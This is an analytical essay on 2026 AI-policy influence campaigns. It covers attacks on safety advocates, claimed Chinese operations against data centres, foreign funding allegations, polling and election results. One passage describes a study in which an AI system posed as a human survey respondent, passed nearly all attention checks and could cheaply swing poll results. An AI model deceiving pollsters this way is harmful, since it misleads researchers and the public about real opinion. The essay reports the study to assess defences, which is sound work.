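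Using AI tools, Johnston searched X for keywords associated with the attacks, collected more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or criticising METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. All nine became much more common after Coxon's resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had links to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz or political groups including Leading the Future. Others, such as the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, had no known ties to the industry, and a few critics came from the left. Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are working to publicise AI risk.

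The study shows that people with an interest in the outcome took an active part in the backlash. It cannot show what share of the backlash they made up, because Johnston chose accounts that were already pushing the message. Suppose that 5,000 accounts attacked the safety movement that month, and a researcher examined the 50 most persistent and found industry ties in 30. In the sample, 60 per cent of accounts have ties. But nobody has examined the other 4,950. If none of them has ties, the true share is

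30 ÷ 5,000 = 0.6 per cent,

and if all of them do, it is

(30 + 4,950) ÷ 5,000 = 99.6 per cent.

The 60 per cent figure is compatible with almost any answer. Collecting more posts from the same 50 accounts would not help, so 10,000 posts is less impressive than it sounds.

The answer also depends on whether one counts accounts, posts or views. If the 30 connected accounts posted 100 times each and the other 4,970 posted twice each, the connected accounts would be 0.6 per cent of the critics but would have written 23 per cent of the posts. Their share of views might be even larger if they had more followers than the others.

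The sudden rise in attacks doesn't distinguish paid critics from sincere ones either, since both would react to the same news. A hostile researcher could use Johnston's method to discredit the other side by searching for posts about extinction and studying the most persistent accounts. Many of those accounts would belong to employees of safety nonprofits, but it would be equally wrong to conclude that most of Coxon's sympathisers were paid.

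A better study would draw a random sample from all posts about the resignation, whichever side they took. Researchers would then look up each author's employer and funding without being told which side the post took, and report the results separately for accounts, posts and views. They would also need to distinguish open ties from concealed ones, because only concealed ties mislead readers.

The evidence of hidden sponsorship is stronger for some attacks. Model Republic reported in November that some of the articles behind Urban Legend's tracking links attacked "AI doomers". An accusation based on the posts that shared those links does not require guessing how much of the wider backlash was sincere.

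## Foreign amplification and the opposition to data centres

In 2026 American officials accused another group of AI's critics, opponents of data centres, of serving foreign interests. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told an audience in May that this opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money", according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, which carries NPR's reporting. He told Fox Business the same month that places trying to build data centres were "getting bombarded" with foreign propaganda, according to WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*.

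Remarks like these conflate three claims: that foreign accounts posted against data centres, that foreign money reached the groups opposing them, and that foreign action caused the opposition. Each needs its own evidence, because a Chinese account can post without anyone reading it, and a Swiss foundation can give money to a charity that already opposed data centres.

### What the Chinese accounts did

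The best evidence of covert posting comes from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (10 June 2026). OpenAI had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China, where it does not allow access to its models. The users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

OpenAI named one cluster "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators probably belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. Posing as Americans, they asked ChatGPT for cartoons and short comments about capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. They wanted the comments to blame data centres for rising auction prices and argue that ordinary households would pay. Accounts on X that appeared to be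 fake then posted the results beside links to genuine news stories.

The same operators also tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad. They uploaded reports on their own methods, including one on Facebook that recommended believable everyday personas, backup accounts and staged conversations between accounts. These documents are strong evidence of an intent to deceive because they show the operators planning to invent participants.

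The other cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons attacking American trade and technology policy. Its operators specified that the cartoons should show President Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. One operator called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. OpenAI could not establish which institution employed the operators.

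OpenAI could connect ChatGPT users to accounts on X because the accounts had posted text and images generated by its models. A second group of accounts had falsely claimed since late 2025 that their ChatGPT data had been compromised. The evidence linking this group to the network was weaker, because none of its accounts had posted text from OpenAI's models. But they repeatedly promoted the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts, and once, members of both groups quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. Every account that quoted it looked fake, was created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. Shared behaviour of this kind is ordinary evidence of coordination, and OpenAI described the two groups only as "likely" parts of one network.

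OpenAI has an interest in the subject because it needs data centres and one of the networks was attacking it. It published screenshots but no list of accounts. Outsiders could look for the posts in the screenshots, but they could not inspect the prompts, VPN connections or uploaded work reports, on which the attribution to China mostly depends. OpenAI's finding that the campaign failed is easier to believe, because a company seeking sympathy would have had more reason to exaggerate the campaign's success.

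### How far the posts spread

OpenAI graded the activity on the Breakout Scale, which investigators use to compare influence operations. Ben Nimmo, who now leads OpenAI's threat investigations, devised the scale in 2020. "Breakout" means that a message spreads beyond the community where the operators planted it.

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One platform, with no breakout |
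| Two | Breakout on one platform, or several platforms with no breakout |
| Three | Several platforms, with breakout on more than one |
| Four | Beyond social media, into the mainstream press |
| Five | Amplification by celebrities or other prominent people |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

OpenAI put the activity in Category One because most of the posts it found had little or no visible engagement. Nimmo told reporters that the debate "existed already."

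The grade may be slightly too low, because OpenAI also wrote that the data-centre operators' material appeared on several platforms, which would make it Category Two even without a breakout. The difference hardly affects the conclusion, but it shows that a grade depends on which posts investigators find.

The scale measures how widely content spreads, not whether it persuades people. A high grade does not prove that an operation worked, because a celebrity might share a false story without changing anyone's mind. A low grade is more informative, because a post cannot persuade many people if few see it.

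X announced a similar finding in August. Axios reporter Josephine Walker (2026), in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, wrote that the company had identified 200,000 accounts suspected of belonging to Chinese influence operations. About 200 of them had posted about AI and energy in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate". That is

200 ÷ 200,000 = 0.1 per cent.

Whoever ran the 200,000 accounts seems to have had little interest in data centres. X's owner, Elon Musk, also has an AI business that relies on data centres, so X had no obvious motive to understate the number.

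### Rare earths, state media and Facebook pages

OpenAI compared the false stories about its user data with a 2022 Chinese campaign in which a network known as Spamouflage or DRAGONBRIDGE used fake accounts to disparage Lynas Rare Earths over a processing plant it planned in Texas. The network later attacked the Canadian company Appia Rare Earths & Uranium and the American company USA Rare Earth after announcements of new North American production. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security firm Mandiant judged that the campaign was meant to harm competitors to China's dominant rare-earth industry.

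In that case, the targets and timing suggested a motive. The attacks on OpenAI fit the pattern reasonably well because they also concentrated on one company, but the posts about electricity prices fit it less well because they repeated a general complaint many Americans already had. That precedent makes further Chinese operations against AI companies plausible, but it does not show that the operation against data centres was large.

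A broader study came from Alethea, which sells online threat monitoring. *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026) counted roughly 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media between January and June, or about four a day. Most of this was open propaganda. China Daily does not hide a sponsor when it publishes an article on American electricity bills under its own name, although readers who see the article reposted may not know where it came from.

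In *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, Grayson Richards (2026) checked Alethea's examples and found that nearly all translated, reposted or reworked American journalism and research. Pro-Russian accounts had shared thermal images from the American broadcaster PBS, and Chinese outlets had repeated concerns about household bills that Reuters and the New York Times had already covered. Such articles can be true and still serve a government's purposes.

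Alethea did find that a Russian operation called Storm-1516 had published false stories about a data centre, including one about an alleged earthquake, on imitations of the technology sites TechCrunch and Gizmodo, but the data centre is in Armenia. Anonymous operators in Bangladesh also ran Facebook groups named after US states, such as "Life in Oklahoma" and "Only in Montana", which shared AI-generated images attacking data centres. Dina Sadek, an analyst at the social media research company Graphika, told WIRED that pages of this kind may exist only "for monetization purposes". If so, they deceived readers about who ran them to earn advertising income, not on behalf of a government.

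Graphika had tracked the debate for a year and concluded that Americans were leading it. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who helped uncover the 686 AI-written political accounts on X, told NPR in June that his team hadn't "found much" either. He said that Chinese bots were not posting much about the subject and that Chinese state media seemed keener to promote China's own data centres. He could not rule out secret payments to influencers. X's announcement two months later showed that a platform can find accounts that outsiders miss, though X did not find many.

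Alethea wrote that foreign actors "did not create this grievance". When Richards asked about the effects, the company replied that it had not tried to measure impact in its analysis and that "to suggest so would be dishonest". Its warning that the activity could disrupt construction projects is therefore only a forecast.

### The foreign donors

Two advocacy groups supplied most of the figures behind the claims about money. One, the Bitcoin Policy Institute, mainly promotes cryptocurrency and also campaigns for American leadership in computing. It published the first report, *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), on 18 May. Sam Lyman, who wrote the report, is a former adviser and chief speechwriter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Domino Theory. The other group, the American Energy Institute, was called the Texas Natural Gas Foundation until 2023,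 according to DeSmog's *American Energy Institute (AEI)*.

Lyman described three "vectors" of foreign influence: state media, a network of nonprofits funded by the businessman Neville Roy Singham, and donations from foreign billionaires. The American Energy Institute counted the money that foreign donors gave to 12 organisations that oppose data centres.

| Source of money | Connection abroad | Reported sum | Recipients |
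|---|---|---|---|
| Neville Roy Singham | American living in Shanghai | About $278 million, 2017–2023 | Six US nonprofits |
| Hansjörg Wyss | Swiss | Nearly $14 million | Four groups that signed a letter for a moratorium |
| Oak Foundation | British founder, offices in Geneva | More than $750 million in a decade | More than 150 US groups |
| All donors in the American Energy Institute's count | Mainly Switzerland, Britain and Denmark | More than $39 million | 12 groups |

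Some of these sums overlap, so they cannot be added together. They also measure donations to organisations, not spending on campaigns against data centres. The Washington Free Beacon's *Foreign Donors Fuel US Data Center Opposition, Records Show* divides Wyss's nearly $14 million into $7.5 million for the Indivisible Project, $4.4 million for Americans for Financial Reform, $2.1 million for the Sierra Club and $50,000 for Greenpeace USA. All four also work on other causes. The figures support the claim that European donors finance American groups that oppose data centres, but not the claim that China does.

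Singham is the link to China, and there is good reason to examine the funding closely. The House Ways and Means Committee (2026) cited public reports that Singham and his wife, Jodie Evans, sent more than $20 million to the nonprofit The People's Forum between 2017 and 2022, through shell companies and funds that obscure the source of a donation. The People's Forum has acknowledged his support. Evans co-founded the anti-war group CodePink, which campaigns openly against data centres. The New York Times found that organisations in Singham's network had supplied about a quarter of CodePink's budget.

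But Singham is American, so his money is foreign only in that he lives abroad, unless someone else provides or directs it. Lyman quotes Indian police, who alleged in a separate case against a news site in the network that the Chinese government was the "ultimate paymaster". According to Michigan Public, several American groups named in Lyman's report told the Washington Post that they had no Chinese funding or involvement.

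Much of what Lyman quotes from Singham's network also concerns a different issue, American restrictions on chip exports, which the think tank Tricontinental had been attacking since 2021. The quoted CodePink article on data centres appeared in January 2026, when the national campaign for a moratorium was already under way.

### A grant and an instruction

The Institute for Policy Innovation, a free-market think tank, cited the $39 million as proof of a "manufactured opposition campaign funded from abroad" in an article urging officials to read the American Energy Institute's report. This argument omits several steps between the foreign money and local opposition. A foreign foundation gives money to a national charity, whose American staff choose how to spend it within the terms of the grant. The charity may sign an open letter or publish advice on opposing a data centre. Residents may read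 the advice, and some may then attend a hearing.

Adding up foreign donations to groups that oppose data centres can overstate foreign support for that opposition. Suppose a charity spends $100 million a year, including $1 million on opposing data centres, and a foreign foundation gives it $2 million to protect forests. A report that adds up donations will count $2 million of foreign money for an opponent of data centres, twice what the charity spends on the issue. The grant may still free other money for opposing data centres, as Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action can free money for elections, but nobody can calculate how much from the size of the grant alone.

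Covert direction means that a foreign sponsor tells people what to do or say and conceals its role, much as Entergy did in New Orleans. Evidence of it here would be a message from a foreign official to a local organiser, a payment that depended on attending a hearing, or a contract that required secrecy. The two institutes' reports contain grant lists, tax records and published articles, which help trace money but do not show anyone giving residents orders.

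Lyman treats two handbooks for local campaigners, one from the AI Now Institute and one from MediaJustice, as "coordinated playbooks". The groups published them under their own names, within weeks of each other. Following one is no more suspect than signing a form letter.

Some officials think grants alone may make a group a foreign agent. The signatories of a letter held by the Nebraska Attorney General's Office asked the Justice Department to investigate more than 150 recipients of foreign donations under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which covers people who act for a foreign principal. A group's correspondence with its donor could show whether it took instructions. A lawful donation can still support a deceptive campaign. For example, it would be wrong for a local committee to tell its neighbours that it had no outside funding while a national charity paid its organiser, whether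 the charity's money was foreign or domestic.

### The accusations in Utah

The most specific accusation came from Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor and television personality who planned Stratos, a 40,000-acre data centre in Utah. Hundreds of people protested in Box Elder County after its commissioners approved the project in May. O'Leary then told Fox News that his staff had examined IP addresses and found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese government. He named the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah and Elevate Strategies, a consultancy that works for Democratic candidates.

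Platforms normally keep these addresses private. Even if O'Leary's staff had obtained them, a Utah resident would be expected to have a Utah address, and the address would not show who paid that resident.

NPR checked the Alliance's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. That is hard to reconcile with a long-running flow of millions of dollars from China, though a 2024 filing could not show money that arrived in 2026. The Alliance's communications director, Elizabeth Hutchings, said the staff had laughed at the claim. Gabi Finlayson, a partner at Elevate, said that nobody paid the firm to make content, "let alone any foreign government".

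O'Leary later said that he had "no evidence" for the accusation, according to Richards, and now faces a defamation suit over it. Meanwhile, five Box Elder County residents sued over the project with the Alliance's help, complaining that officials had not consulted them adequately, a local grievance that O'Leary's theory about Beijing would not explain. He agreed to shrink the data centre to a quarter of its planned size after the president of the Utah Senate raised concerns.

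### What would show that foreign action caused the opposition

Data Center Watch, a research firm, counted 396 active opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 in its next report, which covered the first three months of 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The foreign operators OpenAI identified were posting about data centres that winter. They therefore contributed little or nothing to the formation of the 396 earlier groups, though they may have helped the rapid growth that followed. The stronger reason to doubt their influence is that almost nobody engaged with their posts.

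Lyman's own argument from timing is weaker. In December 2025 more than 230 organisations signed a letter demanding a national moratorium, and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill with similar terms 107 days later. Lyman takes this speed as a sign of coordinated advocacy rather than spontaneous opposition. He doesn't show how long such bills usually take, and even an unusually fast one could come from American groups lobbying an American senator who agreed with them. He also describes a panel that Sanders held in April with two Chinese AI experts as the "culmination" of the influence campaign, but the panel took place a month after Sanders introduced the bill, so it cannot have prompted it.

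As with the Future of Life Institute's advertisements in five states, better evidence would come from comparing places that the material reached with similar places that it did not. The Facebook pages with local names would make this possible, because their audiences presumably varied from county to county. Suppose that opposition rose from 45 to 65 per cent in counties where many people saw such pages, and from 45 to 63 per cent in similar counties where few did. The estimated effect would be

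(65 − 45) − (63 − 45) = 2 percentage points,

and not the full 20. Researchers would also need to check that opposition had not already been rising faster in the first group, since people who dislike data centres are more likely to follow pages that attack them.

A distinctive falsehood could also help trace an operation's reach. If residents at a hearing repeated an invented statistic that first appeared on a covert account, they had probably encountered the operation's material, directly or through someone else. This method would not work for the posts that OpenAI found because they drew on genuine reporting about prices, so a resident who complains about a capacity auction may have read about it in the newspaper.

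Foreign involvement could matter in particular places without explaining the whole movement. A second report by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which it presents online as *Anatomy of a Psy-op*, lists 21 campaigns against data centres by the Party for Socialism and Liberation in 14 states. Andy Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, notes that groups Singham funds overlap with the party's leadership. Masley, who describes himself as pro-market, accepts that these groups helped to block projects in one or two places, but adds that many angry residents were on their side. Even if the party had founded a separate group for each campaign, its 21 would be only

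21 ÷ 833 = 2.5 per cent

of the groups that Data Center Watch counted. To show that the party decided the outcome anywhere, an investigator would need to know who started the local campaign, whether residents had objected before the party arrived, and what would probably have happened without it.

### The official inquiries

Members of Congress nevertheless treated the reports as grounds for investigation. On 4 June Brett Guthrie, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, led a letter asking the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing. President Trump told reporters that day that he was "not worried about it", according to E&E News' *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*. On 10 June Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department for a full investigation. In the letter from his office, he acknowledged that Americans had "valid concerns" about energy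 costs and natural resources. Representative Gooden's office (2026) sent the department another letter on 21 July.

These requests share a source, and the four people repeating its report add no evidence to it. Guthrie's and Gooden's letters both cite the Bitcoin Policy Institute, and Cotton's description of "a recent report" matches Lyman's. O'Leary had used one of the institute's graphics in a video.

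By September Trump had changed his mind. In *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents*, Ken Klippenstein (2026) quotes a post of 14 September in which Trump described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and said that only China was happy about it. Klippenstein, a critic of the administration, reports that the Justice Department warned the same week that people who further a foreign power's goals in public, including at demonstrations, may have to notify the government. Millions of Americans could share one of Beijing's goals by accident. For example, a resident who opposes a data centre because they want a lower electricity bill is not China's agent, even if Chinese officials would also like the project to fail.

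Congress has concentrated on Singham's network. In September, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, the chairmen of the House Ways and Means Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called on the tax authorities to examine China-linked money behind the opposition, as Nomani and Mizell (2026) reported in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*. House investigators then gave three nonprofits until 20 October to produce records and threatened to question 21 people under oath, according to WBAP's *Chinese Communist Party-Linked Nonprofits Took Millions In Donations. Now Congress Wants Answers* (2026).

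None of these inquiries appears to have published findings by early December 2026. The nonprofits' records could show where Singham's money came from and whether anyone in China attached instructions to it, but investigators would have to ask people in Box Elder County why they protested.

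## Measuring public opinion without counting messages

Letters, posts and sign-ups come from people who chose to submit them, or from someone using invented identities. In a probability survey, the pollster chooses whom to ask, so an advocacy group cannot add its own members to the sample, even if it can double the number of emails reaching Congress in an afternoon.

For example, Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll of 2,140 adults that AP-NORC, a research centre partly run by the Associated Press, carried out from 24 to 28 September 2026. The respondents belonged to a standing panel whose members the pollster had selected at random and invited. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points, which is larger than the usual formula gives:

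1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 2,140) = 0.021, or 2.1 points.

Pollsters have to count some answers more heavily than others to make a sample match the population, which makes the results less precise. Here, 2,140 interviews gave about the same precision as 1,140 from a perfect random sample. Weighting can make up for a shortage of young people, but it cannot fully correct for the absence of people who refuse all surveys if they also think differently about AI from those who respond.

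A survey can test whether most Americans want something, but it is much less useful for finding out why. If a hidden campaign had persuaded half the country, an accurate poll would find that half the country agreed, and the campaign's sponsor could cite the poll as proof of independent support.

Repeating a survey question helps a little in explaining why opinion changed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reported that opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49 per cent in February and March to 61 per cent in June and July. Over the same months, the shares who expected AI to harm the country and who wanted more regulation hardly changed, so a general rise in fear of AI is unlikely to be the cause. New projects, protests, electricity bills and campaigns aimed specifically at data centres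 all remain possible causes. The foreign posts that officials blamed reached too few people to be a likely cause, but the poll alone could not rule them out.

### What Americans say about AI

The main surveys of 2026 show that most Americans think AI is moving too fast and the government is doing too little about it. The Next Web (2026) summarises one by Pew Research Center, and *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) presents one by the University of Southern California (USC).

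| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | February | 5,119 adults | About two-thirds said AI was advancing too quickly |
| Annenberg | 16 June to 19 July | 1,320 adult citizens | 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 8% too much |
| AP-NORC | 24 to 28 September | 2,140 adults | 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly |
| USC | October | 2,980 adults | 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI |

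The table shows demand for regulation eight points higher in October than in summer. This may reflect a real rise, or it may reflect differences between the two pollsters and their panels. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is better evidence of a change because it compares results from the same pollster over time. In October, 66 per cent wanted more regulation, six points more than in December 2025, and 12 per cent wanted less.

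People can want AI regulated without trusting the government to do it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Between 2024 and 2026, this figure rose from 54 to 74 per cent among Democrats and fell from 70 to 61 per cent among Republicans. The change of president during that period probably explains the reversal better than either side's advertising does.

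Many people also say they fear extinction when a pollster raises it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, though only 38 per cent were very concerned. Asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. These results are compatible with the Seismic Foundation's finding that existential risk ranks last among people's worries about AI, because someone can be concerned about a danger when an interviewer names it but seldom think about it otherwise.

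The Quinnipiac poll came out three weeks after Jacob Coxon's widely read resignation from Anthropic. It found that 53 per cent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. If the resignation changed public opinion, the change did not show up in answers to that question.

### How much people care

Pollsters use the term *salience* for how important an issue is to people. A person may want stricter AI laws and still vote entirely on the price of food.

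AI was not the main issue of the November 2026 elections. About four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, healthcare and the Iran war first. Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly wanted politicians to make AI a priority, but a lower one than inflation and the economy.

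CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) seems to point the other way, since its exit polls found data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. But a voter can name several major factors and only one top issue. A campaigner who wants the subject to look decisive will quote the question about major factors, and an opponent will quote the one about the top issue.

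How much voters care about an issue affects what political money can achieve. Piper (2026) argues in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the cryptocurrency industry could frighten politicians because few voters were paying attention to crypto, whereas Americans are beginning to care intensely about AI. The surveys support the claim about AI more clearly for data centres than for AI laws, where they mostly measure whether people agree, not how strongly they feel.

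### Two questions about the same building

In March 2026 two reputable pollsters asked Americans about data centres near their homes and got answers 22 points apart. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that Gallup asked people between 2 and 18 March whether they would favour or oppose "a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence", strongly or somewhat. With no middle answer offered, 71 per cent were opposed and 27 per cent in favour.

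Annenberg's spring survey, which finished the same month, asked whether people would support or oppose new data centres in their area, and let them choose neither. This time 49 per cent were opposed and 21 per cent in favour. Most of the difference disappears if one counts only the people who took a side:

- Gallup: 71 ÷ (71 + 27) = 72 per cent opposed
- Annenberg: 49 ÷ (49 + 21) = 70 per cent opposed

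Both surveys found that opponents outnumbered supporters by more than two to one. The results differed more on strong opposition, which was 48 per cent in Gallup's survey and 31 per cent in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's. A missing middle option should mainly affect people with mild views, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Gallup's mention of AI may have led some people to give stronger answers, and the two pollsters may have reached different kinds of people.

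The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* surveyed 3,200 adults using nearly the same wording as Gallup. It found 65 per cent opposed and fewer than 20 per cent in favour, so at least 15 per cent gave some other answer. The safest claim to quote from these surveys is that opponents clearly outnumber supporters, because the "seven in ten" figure depends on one form of the question.

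Comparisons within a single survey avoid much of this trouble. Gallup also asked, in parallel wording, about a local nuclear power plant, and 53 per cent were opposed, 18 points fewer than for a data centre. In more than two decades, Gallup has never found more than 63 per cent opposed to a nuclear plant.

Gallup interprets its result as a "not in my backyard" attitude. That can't be the whole explanation, because 62 per cent of the 1,000 adults surveyed in July for Verasight's *Most Americans use AI, but oppose building more data centers* (2026) opposed building more data centres in the country as a whole.

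Many people, however, had no settled opinion about the effects of data centres, which left campaigns on both sides, open or covert, plenty of people to try to persuade. In January, Pew Research Center surveyed 8,512 adults about several of these effects for *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026). Thirty-nine per cent said data centres were mostly bad for the environment and 4 per cent said mostly good, leaving 57 per cent who said neither. On local jobs, 25 per cent said mostly good and 15 per cent said mostly bad.

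### Polls that a campaign pays for

Sponsors can word a poll question to get the answer they want. In June 2026 The Tech Oversight Project released its own polls from the districts of two members of Congress who had drafted a bill to override state AI laws. It reported that two-thirds of voters in one district would think twice about a candidate who supported "stripping state chatbot protections". Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* quotes the phrase "chaotic patchwork of state rules" from an advertisement against Alex Bores. An industry group that described the same bill as a cure for such a patchwork might well find a majority in favour. Few voters would have heard of the bill before the interviewer described it, so both polls would largely measure reactions to the description.

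Sponsors can also choose which results to publish. If opinion is evenly divided and a sponsor commissions 20 impartial polls of 1,000 people each, the most favourable poll will typically show about 53 per cent on the sponsor's side by chance alone.

Safety groups and companies should meet the same standard for a poll they want others to believe. They should publish the exact questions in the order asked, how the pollster found respondents, and the results of every question, including those that don't help their case. A political sponsor doesn't make a result wrong. Navigator Research, a progressive project that also advises on political messages, found 66 per cent support for more regulation, which is lower than USC's 76 per cent.

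### Software that answers questionnaires

Many cheaper polls use opt-in panels, whose members sign up online and earn small payments for answering questions. Because members choose to join, a campaign can sign up its own respondents, and it can now use software instead of people to do this.

In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College published an experiment in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in which an AI system took surveys while posing as a person. It kept to an invented age, background and education, remembered its earlier answers and wrote in a style that suited its education. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attention checks, the trap questions that pollsters use to remove careless respondents and simple bots. Westwood calculated that adding between 10 and 52 AI responses, at about five cents each, would have changed the predicted winner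 in seven national polls before the 2024 presidential election.

Those polls were close. A lopsided result takes more effort to overturn, though not much more money. If 640 of 1,000 genuine respondents say AI is developing too quickly, a campaign would need 280 fake responses on the other side to bring the figure down to half:

640 ÷ (1,000 + 280) = 50 per cent.

At five cents each, 280 fake responses would cost $14. The campaign would also have to create a panel account for each one without the company noticing, which is probably harder. The experiment showed that the deception is possible, but not how often anyone has used it in a published poll.

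Westwood proposes that survey companies verify that participants are real people. They can check identity documents, limit how many surveys an account may take, or telephone a sample of respondents. Each check adds cost, and some honest people will refuse to show identification. Adding more trap questions is unlikely to be enough, since Westwood's system also passed ones designed to expose software.

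Recruiting people at random protects a poll from invented participants, because nobody can join without an invitation. A genuine panel member can still let a chatbot fill in the form, but that affects only their own response. To do this on a large scale, an outside campaign would have to find and recruit the panel's members.

### Acts that are harder to fake

People also show what they want by doing things that take time or money, such as attending a public hearing, or that officials check. The hired audience in New Orleans showed that a full room is weak evidence until someone checks who is in it. A council could ask speakers for their address and whether anyone had paid them, which would have caught the actors or forced them to lie on the record. Even a room full of verified constituents would overrepresent people with free evenings and strong views, so turnout is better evidence of how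 strongly people feel than of how many agree.

Donations are a useful sign of public opinion when many people give small amounts. In October Hashim and Irwin reported that Leading the Future had received no new donations in the previous quarter, while Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that favours stronger AI rules, had announced $1.65 million. If the $1.65 million came in gifts of $50, it would represent 33,000 people, but a few wealthy employees of AI companies could also have supplied it. The number of donors is therefore a better measure of public support than the total. The National Smokers Alliance claimed three million members, but the small total of their dues cast doubt on that figure.

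A secret ballot is even harder to flood, because election officials check eligibility and count each voter once. In June 2026, Monterey Park, a Californian city of 62,000 people, voted on a permanent ban on data centres, and The Tech Oversight Project reported that 86 per cent were in favour.

On 3 November voters elsewhere decided another 41 local measures. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, reports that voters sided with limiting data centres in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

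These results are unusually good evidence because opposing data centres meant voting yes on some measures and no on others. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and defeated 13 that would have allowed or supported them. Some people tend to vote yes, or to vote no when in doubt, but neither habit could produce both results.

The towns were not a random sample, however. Measures usually reach the ballot where a project has already caused an argument, and 21 of the 41 were in Ohio (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Trapnell also cites a Bowling Green State University poll in which 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban, so support for a ban there was not confined to towns that held a vote.

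A strong Democratic turnout may have increased the margins, since the party gained a net 262 or more state legislative seats that day. Turnout is unlikely to explain the results by itself, because CBS News found that most Republican voters also opposed a data centre in their area. The votes against data centres also weren't votes on AI. Gallup's respondents mostly gave water, energy, pollution and quality of life as their reasons, and fewer mentioned AI itself.

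### Elections with AI money in them

Votes for candidates are much weaker evidence of public opinion on AI, because voters are also choosing a person and a party. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Bores, who lost the June primary. Hashim and Irwin point out that the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The advertisements may have hurt Bores, or voters may have preferred Lasher, but the result doesn't show that the district opposed regulation.

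The AI super PACs' biggest bet in the November general election was on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, quotes Public First calling the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the AI money behind Graham at nearly $4.1 million. White also found that the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of the 12 competitive races decided by the next morning.

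Public First's own results were mixed. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado who lost. But it had spent $960,000 in a primary to help Rhett Marques, a Republican in Alabama who lost in November.

Most of the losing candidates in White's list were Republicans. According to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), most voters that year seemed exhausted and exasperated by President Trump, so these candidates might have lost even without AI money in the race. Comparing them with Republicans in similar districts who had no AI money behind them would help separate the effect of the money from the effect of voters' frustration with Trump.

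A high win rate does not prove public support either. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examines the claim that Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, backed winners in about 92 per cent of its races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Any donor can achieve a high win rate by giving small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway.

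### Half a million names and a survey

Build American AI gathered most of its 500,000 "grassroots advocates" through advertisements. The United States has about 265 million adults, so even if every name belongs to a different adult, the list covers

500,000 ÷ 265,000,000 = 0.19 per cent

of them. A random sample of 2,140 people, the size of AP-NORC's, would include about four. Annenberg's summer survey can put the list beside the rest of the public. It interviewed only citizens, so applying its percentages to all adults gives rough numbers.

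| Group | Share of adults | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Say the government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% | 180 million |
| Say it has done about the right amount | 22% | 58 million |
| Say it has done too much | 8% | 21 million |
| On Build American AI's list | 0.19% | 0.5 million |

About 21 million people think there is already too much regulation, roughly 42 times the number of names on the list. Build American AI could therefore have recruited all its advocates from people who already sincerely agreed with it. People who want more regulation still outnumber those who think there is too much by more than eight to one.

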